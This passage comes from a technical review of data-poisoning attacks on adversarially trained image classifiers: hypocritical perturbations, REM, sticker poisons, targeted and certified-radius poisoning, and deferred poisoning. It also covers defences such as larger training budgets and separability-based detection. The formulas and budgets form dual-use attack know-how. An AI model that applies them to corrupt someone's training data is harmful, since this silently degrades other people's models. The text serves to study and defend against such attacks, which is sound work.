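The best crafting radius was 2/255, which makes the surrogate only slightly robust. How long the surrogate was trained mattered less, since anything from 10 to 80 epochs worked well.

The toy model suggests why a very robust surrogate and a completely non-robust one might both do worse. Suppose a feature has strength m on clean data. Adversarial training subtracts the ε that the poison added, so the victim relies on the feature as if its strength were m. At test time, an attacker can push it down to m − ε. The poison therefore does harm by strengthening features with

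$$0 < m < \epsilon,$$

because these help on clean images but an attacker can reverse them. A surrogate with crafting radius ε_c ignores features weaker than ε_c, so its noise strengthens only those with m > ε_c. If ε_c is as large as ε, none of the harmful features remain. If ε_c is zero, the noise also strengthens features that are too weak to influence the victim much. In the toy model this costs the poisoner nothing, because every coordinate has its own budget, but features of a photograph overlap and share the same pixels. A small crafting radius would keep the poisoner from wasting budget on the weakest features. Tao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

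Whether the noise raises or lowers the loss also matters. Fowl and colleagues had already tried adversarially trained surrogates without getting an effective poison. Tao and colleagues attribute this failure to the use of noise that raises the loss. The results on the five architectures above support that explanation, since such noise from the slightly robust surrogate lowers robust accuracy by only two to three points.

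The SVHN results fit Tao and colleagues' theorem less well. Adversarial perturbations should be harmless under the theorem, but on SVHN they lower AutoAttack accuracy by eight points, more than half the effect of hypocritical perturbations. The theorem assumes that the robust feature is more than twice as strong as the poison budget. The drop in clean accuracy from 93.95% to 87.50% suggests that the noise weakened some robust features as well.

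### Measuring the victim's non-robust features

According to the theory, the poisoned model is fragile because it relies more on non-robust features. To check this, Tao and colleagues adapted the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. They took two adversarially trained models f, one trained on clean CIFAR-10 and one on hypocritically poisoned CIFAR-10. For each image x, they picked a random class t and searched for a small perturbation that made the model favour that class:

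$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f(x'),\,t\big).$$

They labelled the new image t, so only non-robust features connected the images to their new labels. They then trained a fresh classifier on each relabelled set and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels. A high score means the non-robust features used by f also predict the class of real images.

The classifier reached 27.46% accuracy when the perturbations came from the model adversarially trained on clean data and 56.77% when they came from the poisoned model, compared with 10% for guessing. So the model trained on clean data still used some useful non-robust features, and the poisoned model had learned many more of them or relied on them more heavily.

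This supports the explanation, though it is less independent of the main result than it looks. A small perturbation changes the poisoned model's prediction more easily, so images made with that model probably contain stronger traces of the class t. Part of the gap between 27.46% and 56.77% may therefore reflect the loss of robustness already measured with AutoAttack. The experiment also shows that the features in question generalize to clean test images, which explains why clean accuracy goes up.

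### When some of the data is clean

In the toy model, one clean example in a hundred is enough to undo most of the damage. Tao and colleagues tested larger shares of clean data on CIFAR-10, comparing victims trained on the full mixture with victims trained on the clean part alone. They again measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD.

| Clean share | Robust accuracy, clean part alone | Robust accuracy, full mixture | Clean accuracy, clean part alone | Clean accuracy, full mixture |
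|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 37.61 | – | 88.07 |
| 10% | 30.65 | 41.51 | 63.90 | 87.49 |
| 20% | 37.99 | 43.66 | 70.99 | 88.30 |
| 40% | 44.95 | 46.98 | 77.11 | 86.46 |
| 60% | 47.17 | 49.20 | 80.33 | 85.29 |
| 80% | 49.78 | 50.56 | 81.60 | 82.72 |
| 100% | 50.63 | 50.63 | 82.17 | 82.17 |

The poison remains much more effective when mixed with clean data than the toy model suggests. With 10% clean data, the victim's robust accuracy is nine points lower than with entirely clean data. The gap shrinks to nearly four points with 40% clean data and disappears at 80%.

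The comparison with the clean part alone is more relevant to an owner who wants to keep others from building a robust model, and it is discouraging because adding the poisoned images makes the victim more robust in every mixture. A competitor with 5,000 clean images and 45,000 poisoned ones gains 11 points of robust accuracy and 24 points of clean accuracy by including the poisoned ones.

Tao and colleagues count an attack as effective if adding the poisoned data does not significantly improve on training with the clean subset alone, a standard they take from Fowl and colleagues. Hypocritical perturbations fail this standard when the clean share of the data is smaller. Tao and colleagues then point out that robust accuracy is often lower than with a fully clean data set, which is true but a weaker standard.

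### REM as a stability attack

Once the training budget reaches 8/255, REM noise of the same size no longer lowers clean accuracy, but Tao and colleagues found that it lowers robust accuracy about as much as their own poison does.

They ran Fu and colleagues' code with its default settings and trained the victim at 8/255. REM averages over random crops and flips (EOT), so they added the same technique to hypocritical perturbations for this comparison, which made the perturbations stronger than in the earlier table.

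| Poison | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.17 | 50.63 | 46.99 | – |
| REM | 85.63 | 35.40 | 33.09 | 1,350 minutes |
| Hypocritical perturbations with EOT | 87.60 | 34.89 | 32.79 | 36 minutes |

Tao and colleagues call their hypocritical perturbations "reliably more effective" than REM because the perturbations did more damage under AutoAttack, the most trustworthy of the tests. But the difference is only 0.30 points, and the standard deviations over three runs are 0.24 for REM and 0.37 for the hypocritical perturbations. REM also did slightly more damage under two of the other attacks. The two poisons are therefore about equally strong in this setting.

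The difference in time is much clearer. REM takes about 38 times as long, mostly because training its surrogate takes nearly 21 hours, compared with 18.5 minutes for the slightly robust surrogate.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, also measured REM's effect at equal budgets. At 8/255, REM raised CIFAR-10 clean accuracy from 81.45% to 83.68% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 50.47% to 37.92%. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* found a similar rise in clean accuracy but did not report robustness in that comparison. A victim who checked only clean accuracy would conclude that adversarial training had defeated REM.

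A likely reason for this behaviour is that REM noise contains more than one kind of pattern. At a small training budget, the victim can fit the training images by using the noise to predict their labels. At 8/255, the attack inside adversarial training can cancel the noise, so the victim has to learn what the objects look like. But REM's surrogate is adversarially trained and also becomes fairly accurate on clean images, as Fang and colleagues observed. Noise that lowers the surrogate's loss should therefore strengthen some real features, as a hypocritical perturbation does. Ordinary error-minimizing noise, which comes from a surrogate without adversarial training, leaves robustness intact.

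The effect seems to depend on the data set. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues found that REM lowered robust accuracy only from 27.95% to 26.55% at equal budgets. Tao and colleagues, who used a similar PGD test but a different training schedule, found that hypocritical perturbations lowered it from 28.38% to 21.51%. REM's success as a stability attack on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of how well it works on other data.

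### Visible stickers

Because REM becomes less effective at larger training budgets, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the poisoner should change the images in a way that adversarial training does not cover. Their alternative is a sticker, a small square in the upper left of each image that covers 3% of its area, or about 31 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. The poisoner may change these pixels by any amount and leaves all others alone.

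The method otherwise resembles ordinary error-minimizing noise. It involves no attack, so making the surrogate takes half an hour, compared with 32.4 hours for REM on Zhang and colleagues' hardware.

The victims use adversarial training with a maximum-norm budget, and Zhang and colleagues measure robust accuracy with PGD at the same radius. REM's poison budget is 8/255 throughout. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

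| Data set and training budget | Clean data | REM | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 88.78 / 67.22 | 51.42 / 31.93 | 70.30 / 50.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 81.45 / 50.47 | 83.68 / 37.92 | 63.69 / 38.39 |
| CIFAR-10, 12/255 | 72.26 / 40.03 | 74.08 / 36.97 | 66.02 / 36.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 62.01 / 32.68 | 63.58 / 31.82 | 60.40 / 32.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 4/255 | 64.43 / 39.20 | 40.68 / 22.30 | 39.69 / 25.93 |
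| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 56.36 / 27.95 | 56.74 / 26.55 | 51.11 / 25.82 |

At 8/255, stickers lower the CIFAR-10 victim's robust accuracy by about 12 points, almost the same drop as with REM, and its clean accuracy by nearly 18 points. This does not contradict Tao and colleagues' bound, because a sticker can turn a black pixel white, which takes the image far outside a ball of radius 8/255. The test radius grows with the training budget in this table, so the lower rows do not show whether a larger budget restores robustness at 8/255.

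These figures are best cases for the victim, because Zhang and colleagues report the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy reached on the test set during training, which may come from different points. They chose these measures because robustness sometimes collapsed late in training on the poisoned data, so reporting only the final model would exaggerate the poison's effect. A victim with clean validation images could stop training before the collapse, but one with only poisoned images might not notice it.

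Stickers are easy to see, which is an obvious weakness. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage, because people who see the mark also learn that the owner does not want them to use the image. They concede that the victim can adapt to any fixed poison.

### Making an adversarially trained model misclassify one image

Another poison in the same paper has a much narrower aim. It alters a small share of the training images so that the victim assigns one particular test image to a class the poisoner chooses. The victim again trains adversarially, but with a budget of only 2/255.

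The method builds on Witches' Brew, an earlier poison by Geiping and colleagues. Training changes a model's weights in the direction given by the gradient of the loss. If the gradient on a poisoned image points the same way as the gradient on the target image with the wrong label, then training on the poisoned image pushes the model towards the wrong answer on the target. Witches' Brew computes these gradients with an ordinary surrogate. Zhang and colleagues use an adversarially trained one and solve

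$$\min_{\|x_p-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon_p} \; D\Big(\nabla_\theta \ell\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{tar}}),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big),\; \nabla_\theta \ell\big(f_\theta(x_p),\,y\big)\Big) \;-\; \lambda\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_p),\,y\big),$$

where x_p is the poisoned version of the training image x, x_tar is the target, y_adv is the wrong label, and D is small when the gradients point in the same direction. The last term raises the loss on the poisoned image itself. The reasoning is that if the loss is already near its maximum, adversarial training cannot change the image much when it looks for a worse version, so the gradient stays roughly as the poisoner planned it. This is a heuristic without a proof.

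Zhang and colleagues altered 4% of CIFAR-10 with a poison budget of 16/255, eight times the adversarial training budget. A ResNet-18 trained on this data misclassified the target as the chosen class in 62.5% of 40 trials, while Witches' Brew never succeeded. On Tiny-ImageNet, the new method succeeded in 97.5% of trials after altering 0.5% of the data, compared with 32.5% for Witches' Brew. Witches' Brew did better against ordinary training on CIFAR-10, succeeding in 95% of trials compared with 40% for the new method.

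The poison transfers badly. VGG-11 victims never misclassified the unaltered target on either data set. On Tiny-ImageNet, they misclassified it in 80% of trials when an attacker also perturbed the target image within the radius used in adversarial training.

Poisons succeed more often when the victim trains for longer. In one CIFAR-10 case with 1% of the data altered, the poison succeeded in none of eight trials after 40 epochs, five after 60, and all eight after 80. In the longer runs, accuracy on perturbed test images had begun to fall as training continued, a problem known as robust overfitting.

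This is evidence against the idea that adversarial training makes a model safe from poisoning in general, but we can conclude little from it about overall robustness. Clean and robust accuracy on the rest of the test set barely changed, and the poisoner had a far larger budget than the victim.

### Shrinking a certified guarantee

PGD and AutoAttack test robustness by searching for perturbations that fool the model. A certified defence instead proves that no perturbation up to some size can change the model's prediction. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) attacked such guarantees by poisoning the training data, more than a year before the work on stability attacks.

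Their target is randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common answer. If the most common class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the answer cannot change under any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

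With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is about 0.32. If the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, the radius falls by a third, to 0.21, although the predicted class is the same. A poison can thus weaken the guarantee considerably without causing any extra mistakes on clean images.

The poison changes images of one class only, within a small maximum-norm budget, and keeps their labels. It minimizes the average certified radius R of that class for the model that the victim ends up with:

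$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon_p} R(\theta^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}\big(\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}\cup\mathcal{D}_{\text{poison}};\,\theta\big).$$

Images that the model misclassifies count as having radius zero. To optimize the poison, the poisoner needs to know how changing it would affect the trained weights. Mehra and colleagues estimate this by approximately solving a system of linear equations instead of differentiating through the whole training run.

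The experiments used three methods to train the victim models. One adds Gaussian noise to the training images, and another, MACER, maximizes the certified radius directly. The third, SmoothAdv, is the only form of adversarial training among them, and its attack targets the smoothed classifier. Poisons designed for ordinary training had little effect on any of the three. On CIFAR-10, one such poison lowered the target class's accuracy from 92.71% to 0.36% under ordinary training, but only from 79.48% to 74.95% under SmoothAdv.

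The new poison can reduce the average certified radius of the target class by more than 30%, and it still works when the victim uses a different training method or network than the poisoner assumed. The certified radius is a lower bound on the perturbation size the model can withstand, so this does not prove that attacks on the class became 30% easier. But users who chose randomized smoothing for its guarantee lose a large part of that guarantee.

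### Deferred poisoning

In *Deferred Poisoning* (AAAI 2026), He, Tian and colleagues present a poison meant to keep validation accuracy normal while making the deployed model fragile. They describe this kind of threat as new, but hypocritical perturbations had the same aim in 2022, and they do not compare the two experimentally. Most of their victim models use ordinary training, which provides little robustness to begin with.

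The poison works through the curvature of the loss. For a small perturbation h of an image x,

$$\ell(x+h) - \ell(x) \;\approx\; \nabla\ell(x)^{\top}h + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h^{\top}Hh,$$

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. If H is large, the loss can be low at x and still rise steeply nearby. The poisoner alternates between two steps:

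$$\min_\theta \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big), \qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon_p} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big) - \mathrm{tr}\big(H^{\top}H\big).$$

The model step trains the surrogate on both clean and poisoned images, so it stays accurate on both. The noise step looks for points with high curvature while keeping the loss low. Computing H takes about eight seconds for CIFAR-10 images, so He and colleagues replace the trace with ‖Hv‖² for a unit vector v, which takes 0.008 seconds to compute. For a random v, ‖Hv‖² is on average the trace divided by the number of pixel values, so it is a reasonable substitute. He and colleagues do not prove that a new model trained on the noisy images will also have high curvature.

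The table gives results for ordinary training with a poison budget of 3/255. The PGD attack at test time has a radius of only 1/255.

| Data set and victim | Clean accuracy, clean data | Clean accuracy, poisoned data | Accuracy under PGD, clean data | Accuracy under PGD, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 89 | 75 | 71 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81 | 76 | 65 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 78 | 73 | 63 | 37 |
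| SVHN, VGG-16 | 95 | 88 | 88 | 53 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94 | 89 | 83 | 61 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 92 | 88 | 81 | 55 |

Deferred poisoning causes a large loss of robustness for such a small poison. With the same poison budget, REM lowers the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 VGG-16 under PGD only from 71% to 67%. Deferred poisoning also makes the model more vulnerable to random noise. When Gaussian noise is added to the test images, the poisoned VGG-16 reaches 45% accuracy, compared with 80% for one trained on clean data.

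The claim that the victim notices nothing holds on Tiny-ImageNet, where clean accuracy falls by at most one point, but not for the VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, which loses 14 points of clean accuracy. The baselines are also weak, since the ResNet-18 reaches only 81% on clean CIFAR-10, where 94 to 95% is normal. A larger poison budget makes the damage easier to notice. At 8/255, the VGG-16's clean accuracy falls to 67%, while its accuracy under PGD is 28%, higher than with the smaller poison.

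In one comparison, He et al. measured the robustness of models trained adversarially on poisoned CIFAR-10. They used DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and expressed the perturbation's length as a percentage of the image's length. Without a defence, the poisoned model averaged 0.39%. Adversarial training with PGD raised this to 0.79%, and TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised it to 0.85%. Ordinary training on clean data gave 1.24%, so on this measure the adversarially trained models were still less robust than an undefended model trained without poison.

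That would be a striking failure of adversarial training, but the comparison omits adversarial training on clean data, so we cannot tell from it how much robustness the poison removed. It also omits the victim's training budget. The budget may have been small, since clean accuracy after adversarial training was 79%, only two points below ordinary training on clean data. The defence proposed by He and colleagues, which penalizes curvature during training, raised robust accuracy to 1.54% and lowered clean accuracy to 71%.

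## Does a larger training budget restore robustness?

A larger training budget does restore robustness on CIFAR-10. When Tao and colleagues raised the victim's training budget from 8/255 to 14/255, robust accuracy on hypocritically poisoned data returned to the level of conventional adversarial training on clean data. The larger budget lowers clean accuracy by about eight points, and the victim needs some idea of how large the poison is to choose it.

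### Why twice the poison budget is enough

A ball of radius ε_p around the poisoned image misses some of the clean image's surroundings, but a larger ball contains them. Let x be a clean training image, x′ = x + δ its poisoned version with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε_p, and v any perturbation that a test-time attacker may use, with ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε. Then

$$\|(x+v)-x'\|_\infty = \|v-\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon+\epsilon_p,$$

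so every point the attacker can reach from x lies within ε + ε_p of x′. The worst loss in the small ball cannot exceed the worst loss in the large one:

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(x+v),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\|u\|_\infty\le\epsilon+\epsilon_p}\ell\big(f(x'+u),y\big).$$

Averaging over the training set gives Theorem 4 in Tao and colleagues' paper, which they state for ε_p = ε. In that case, the adversarial loss on the poisoned data at a budget of 2ε is an upper bound on the adversarial loss on the clean data at a budget of ε. Setting ε to zero, rather than to ε_p, gives the 2021 bound on clean accuracy.

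Like the 2021 bound, the inequality holds for every classifier and poison, but it is useful only if the victim can make the right-hand side small, which is hard at 2ε. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on clean CIFAR-10 at 16/255, it correctly classified only 32.68% of test images under PGD at that radius. If poisoned images were equally hard to classify, the inequality would guarantee a robust accuracy of about 33% at 8/255, which is less than the 35.44% the victim already gets by training at 8/255. The guarantee may be better for hypocritical perturbations, which make images easier to classify, but it could be much worse for a poison designed to keep the adversarial loss high.

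Tao and colleagues prove the inequality only for the training images. A model that is robust on those may still fail on new ones, and the gap between training and test accuracy tends to be larger for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy.

### The budget needed in the toy model

In the Gaussian model with one strong coordinate and many weak ones, a budget below 2ε can be enough. The hypocritical poison raises the mean of each weak coordinate from η to η + ε, and adversarial training with budget b shrinks it by b. The weights the victim ends up with are therefore proportional to

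$$w_{\text{strong}} = 1+\epsilon-b, \qquad w_{\text{weak}} = \max(\eta+\epsilon-b,\;0).$$

By Theorem 3, the weak weights reach zero when the training budget b is ε + η. The resulting robust classifier uses only the strong coordinate. At any lower budget, the classifier still uses all the weak coordinates.

The table shows the results of these formulas for the earlier example, with η = 0.1, ε = 0.2, σ = 1/3 and 300 weak coordinates. Both accuracies are for clean test data, and the attacker's radius is 0.2.

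| Training budget | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (ε) | 1.00 | 0.10 | over 99.99% | 0.05% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.05 | over 99.99% | 4.2% |
| 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.02 | over 99.99% | 66.1% |
| 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.01 | over 99.99% | 91.7% |
| 0.30 (ε + η) | 0.90 | 0 | 99.87% | 99.2% |
| 0.40 (2ε) | 0.80 | 0 | 99.87% | 99.2% |

Most of the robustness returns just before the training budget reaches the threshold ε + η, so a victim who falls slightly short loses little. Exceeding the threshold does no harm in this model until the budget reaches 1 + ε, when it removes the strong coordinate as well.

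Tao and colleagues describe ε + η as the budget needed to ensure robustness at radius ε, which is true only if ε is at least η. If ε is smaller than η, the weak coordinates remain useful under attack, so the victim has no reason to remove them. Theorem 4 also shows that a budget of 2ε is sufficient, and in this case 2ε is smaller than ε + η.

Photographs contain features of many different strengths, so they should have no sharp threshold, and only experiments can show which budget works best.

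### Larger budgets and augmentations on CIFAR-10

Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on hypocritically poisoned CIFAR-10 with training budgets between 8/255 and 16/255, keeping the poison budget and the test-time radius at 8/255. They used standard adversarial training with PGD and two variants, TRADES and MART. TRADES penalizes differences between the model's predictions on an image and its perturbed version, and MART gives extra weight to misclassified images. The best training budget was 14/255 for standard adversarial training and MART, and 12/255 for TRADES.

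They also kept the budget at 8/255 and added one of four data augmentations: random noise, Gaussian blur, Cutout (which blanks out part of each image) or AutoAugment (an automatically chosen mix of image transformations). The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over three runs.

| Training data and defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
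| Clean data, 8/255 | 82.17 | 50.63 | 46.99 |
| Poisoned data, 8/255 | 88.07 | 37.61 | 35.44 |
| Poisoned, 8/255 with random noise | 87.62 | 38.35 | 36.25 |
| Poisoned, 8/255 with Gaussian blur | 83.95 | 42.80 | 40.07 |
| Poisoned, 8/255 with Cutout | 88.26 | 39.77 | 37.61 |
| Poisoned, 8/255 with AutoAugment | 86.24 | 40.19 | 35.07 |
| Poisoned, 14/255 | 80.00 | 52.92 | 48.63 |
| Poisoned, TRADES at 12/255 | 79.63 | 51.77 | 47.83 |
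| Poisoned, MART at 14/255 | 77.29 | 53.82 | 47.67 |

All three methods with larger budgets restore accuracy under AutoAttack to at least 46.99%, the level that training at 8/255 reaches on clean data. The differences among them are about as large as the variation between runs, so the choice of method matters much less than the budget. Based on these results, Tao and colleagues recommend a training budget of about 1.5 to 1.75 times the radius the victim wants to withstand.

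The augmentations restore much less robustness. Blur, the best of them, recovers 4.6 of the 11.6 points that the poison removes, but it lowers clean accuracy by four points. AutoAugment helps against PGD but not against AutoAttack, so its apparent benefit is probably not real robustness. Tao and colleagues did not combine blur with a larger budget, although the two might work well together.

### The missing baseline

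These results compare a victim trained on poisoned data at 14/255 with one trained on clean data at 8/255. A fairer comparison would give both victims the same choice of budgets, because training on clean data at a larger budget might also improve robustness. Tao and colleagues do not report results for clean data at 14/255, so the poison may still reduce the victim's robustness in a way this comparison doesn't reveal.

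The closest evidence comes from *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018). It reports results for models trained on clean data with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 pixel steps out of 255, all tested with PGD at 8. A budget of 4 gave the most robust model, while 1 and 12 gave less robust ones. If the same holds for standard adversarial training, a larger budget would not have helped the victim on clean data, and 46.99% is a reasonable baseline. But this evidence is weak because the experiment used the paper's own training method and predates AutoAttack.

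Zhang and colleagues' models trained on clean CIFAR-10 reached a clean accuracy of 72.26% at 12/255 and 62.01% at 16/255, which suggests roughly 67% at 14/255. The victim trained on poisoned data at 14/255 reaches 80.00%, so the poison seems to raise clean accuracy even at this budget. The toy model predicts such an effect, because in it, training on poisoned data with budget b gives the same classifier as training on clean data with budget b − ε. The victim can therefore make up for the poison by choosing a larger budget.

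### The costs of a larger budget

The victim's clean accuracy falls from 88.07% to 80.00% when the training budget rises to 14/255. The poison had inflated the first figure, which accounts for part of the drop, and the victim is only about two points below a model adversarially trained on clean data. But adversarial training lowers clean accuracy considerably even without poison, and this has not changed since 2022. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture and still shows a substantial loss.

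The victim loses much more accuracy if the data turn out not to be poisoned. By the estimate above, training at 14/255 as a precaution would lower clean accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 from about 82% to about 67%.

Finding the right budget also takes a separate run of adversarial training for each candidate. Tao and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the loss of clean accuracy and the extra training data that large budgets may require. A more serious problem is that the search needs clean images. As in the toy model, choosing by robust accuracy on held-out poisoned images would tend to select ε, the budget that fails. The best budgets in the table were chosen by robust accuracy on clean test images, which a victim with only scraped data doesn't have.

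The recommended range of 1.5 to 1.75ε assumes that the poison budget equals the radius the victim wants to withstand, but a poisoner can choose a larger budget. Against a poison of 16/255, a victim who wants robustness at 8/255 would need a training budget of 24/255 for the inequality to apply. Even on clean data, adversarial training with a training budget of 16/255 leaves only 62% clean accuracy, which limits how far a victim can raise the budget.

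### When can a poison get past adversarial training?

Theorem 4 gives a training budget large enough to protect the victim. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (AAAI 2024), Zhu, Yu and Gao instead examine how much larger than the training budget a poison must be to remain effective. They study its effect on clean accuracy, not robustness.

Their criterion is linear separability. A data set is linearly separable if some linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values, gets every example right. Clean CIFAR-10 is far from linearly separable, since the linear model they trained fits only 46.53% of it. Adversarial training could visit any point within ε_t of a poisoned image, so they ask whether a poison can make this whole set of points linearly separable. If it can, the victim's model could fit the data perfectly under attack by using the noise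 and ignoring the objects.

Theorem 8 shows that this takes only a fixed amount of noise beyond the training budget. Give each class c a random pattern q_c whose entries are all +g or −g, and add it to every image of that class. Let the linear classifier use the patterns themselves as weights. Random patterns with thousands of entries overlap very little, so if g is large enough, the classifier gets every image right:

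$$(x+q_y)\cdot(q_y-q_k) > 0 \quad\text{for every wrong class } k.$$

Now add ε_t more noise in the direction of the same pattern, which brings the poison budget to g + ε_t, and let an attacker add any perturbation u of size up to ε_t. Where q_y and q_k agree, the pixel value does not affect the comparison. Where they differ, the extra noise points towards the correct class and the attacker can at most cancel it. Therefore

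$$\big(x+q_y+\epsilon_t\,\mathrm{sign}(q_y)+u\big)\cdot(q_y-q_k)\;\ge\;(x+q_y)\cdot(q_y-q_k)\;>\;0.$$

This is the counterpart of the cancellation argument about REM. Zhu, Yu and Gao state the theorem for any poison that makes the data separable, but they prove it only for class-wise patterns that do so.

On CIFAR-10, a gap of g = 8/255 is nearly enough to make all the training images linearly separable. With patterns of that size, the linear classifier correctly classified 49,963 of the 50,000 images. The inequality holds for each of those images separately, so a poison of 16/255 could make over 99.9% of the data linearly separable even under attacks of 8/255. The general theory's sufficient condition is met only at a much larger gap, about 73/255 for CIFAR-10's dimensions.

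Theorem 7 replaces the fixed gap with a ratio. A class-wise poison of at most 4ε_t can make the set separable, provided that

$$e^{-d\epsilon_t^2/8}+e^{-d/50}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2NC},$$

where d is the number of pixel values, N the number of images and C the number of classes. Zhu, Yu and Gao use this to explain why training at 2/255 does not stop poisons of 8/255. But for CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, N = 50,000 and C = 10, the condition requires a training budget of at least 48/255 and therefore allows a poison of up to about 194/255. The theorem does not cover the small budgets it is supposed to explain.

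Both theorems show that a poison exists for which a linear classifier fits all the perturbed data. This doesn't prove that adversarial training must fail, because the victim trains a deep network, which could fit the same data by recognizing the objects. To link the theorems to deep networks, Zhu, Yu and Gao rely on earlier evidence that networks learn linear features first and on a small experiment of their own, which together give a plausible reason to expect failure.

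Their remaining theorem sets a minimum poison budget for linear models trained with the hinge loss. Suppose that a classifier's average loss is at least μ₁ on the clean data, and that its loss on the poisoned data plus a penalty on large weights is at most μ₂. If μ₁ > μ₂, then

$$\epsilon_p \;\ge\; \frac{\mu_1}{2\mu_2(C-1)}.$$

With ten classes, the right-hand side is always more than 1/18, or about 14/255. Yet poisons of 8/255 make CIFAR-10 almost perfectly separable, so they cannot satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem therefore cannot explain where adversarial training starts to work on this data set.

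### Measured thresholds for clean accuracy

Zhu, Yu and Gao also tested three poisons of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 against a wide range of training budgets. Region-16 divides the image into 16 regions and shifts each region by a constant that depends on the class. The victims used no random crops or flips. The figures are clean accuracies in per cent.

| Training budget | Region-16 | Error-minimizing noise | REM |
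|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 19.86 | 10.09 | 25.30 |
| 1/255 | 24.32 | 10.01 | 24.92 |
| 2/255 | 29.57 | 10.13 | 28.50 |
| 3/255 | 50.09 | 18.64 | 33.74 |
| 4/255 | 72.13 | 69.92 | 46.01 |
| 6/255 | 77.03 | 76.53 | 76.69 |
| 8/255 | 72.65 | 72.13 | 72.19 |
| 12/255 | 67.65 | 67.23 | 63.16 |
| 16/255 | 62.78 | 61.70 | 53.34 |

For all three poisons, clean accuracy is highest at a training budget of 6/255, which is below the poison budget. A victim who cares only about clean accuracy should therefore train at a smaller budget than one who wants robustness. REM works well when the training budget is half the poison budget but has lost most of its effect by 6/255, which agrees with the comparisons from 2026.

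The separability criterion predicts these thresholds only loosely. Zhu, Yu and Gao argue that training at 6/255 works because it leaves a gap of 2/255 below the poison's budget of 8/255, and noise that small can't make the data separable. Training at 4/255 leaves a gap of 4/255. At that size, Region-16 makes 98.32% of the data separable and error-minimizing noise makes 99.87% separable, so both poisons should still work, but accuracy is already within seven points of its peak. REM makes only 78.49% of the data separable even at the full 8/255, yet it is the strongest poison at a training budget of 4/255. Zhu, Yu and Gao conclude that separability is sufficient for a working poison but not necessary.

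The victim's data augmentation also matters, but the theorems don't account for it. When the victim trains with a budget of 2/255 and no crops or flips, error-minimizing noise keeps accuracy at 10.13%. Fu and colleagues measured 71.43% at the same budget with crops and flips.

### Detecting and removing the noise

A victim who suspects poisoning can use separability as a test. Zhu, Yu and Gao train a linear model or a two-layer network on the whole data set and treat the data as poisoned if training accuracy exceeds 70%, because such simple models cannot fit clean photographs that well. In their other test, they add a constant of 0.5 or −0.5 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, in part of the data and train a deep network on it. They then measure accuracy on the remaining, unshifted part. The shift makes real image content hard to use but hardly affects the poison, so high accuracy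 again indicates poisoning. These are the results for CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Data | Linear model | Two-layer network | Shift of −0.5 | Shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.53 | 57.33 | 49.08 | 42.12 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 99.99 | 99.77 | 97.85 | 100.0 |
| REM | 78.49 | 99.41 | 99.10 | 99.40 |
| Hypocritical perturbations | 77.48 | 99.66 | 98.10 | 94.06 |

Detecting hypocritical perturbations is particularly useful because clean accuracy does not reveal them. The tests need no clean images, so a victim could use them to decide whether a larger training budget is worthwhile, though not to measure the size of the poison. They become unreliable when much of the data is clean. For REM, the test with a shift of −0.5 gives 73.06% when 60% of the images are poisoned, but 60.92%, which is below the 70% threshold, when 40% are. That threshold also comes from only three clean data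 sets, and the tests would wrongly flag an easier clean data set that a linear model can fit.

To remove the noise, Zhu, Yu and Gao adversarially train a two-layer network on the poisoned data, then use it to compute a perturbation for each image that raises the network's loss on that image. They add these perturbations once and train the final model normally with strong augmentation (random resized crops, flips, colour changes and conversion to greyscale). This takes about 80 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 270 for adversarial training. Clean accuracy reaches 88.01% on error-minimizing noise and 79.28% on REM, compared with 84.00% and 81.06% for adversarial training. On error-maximizing noise it reaches only 61.19%, far below adversarial training's 84.75%. Because the final model never trains against an attack, the method is of little use to a victim who wants robustness.

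## Can a poison lower clean accuracy when the training budget matches its own?

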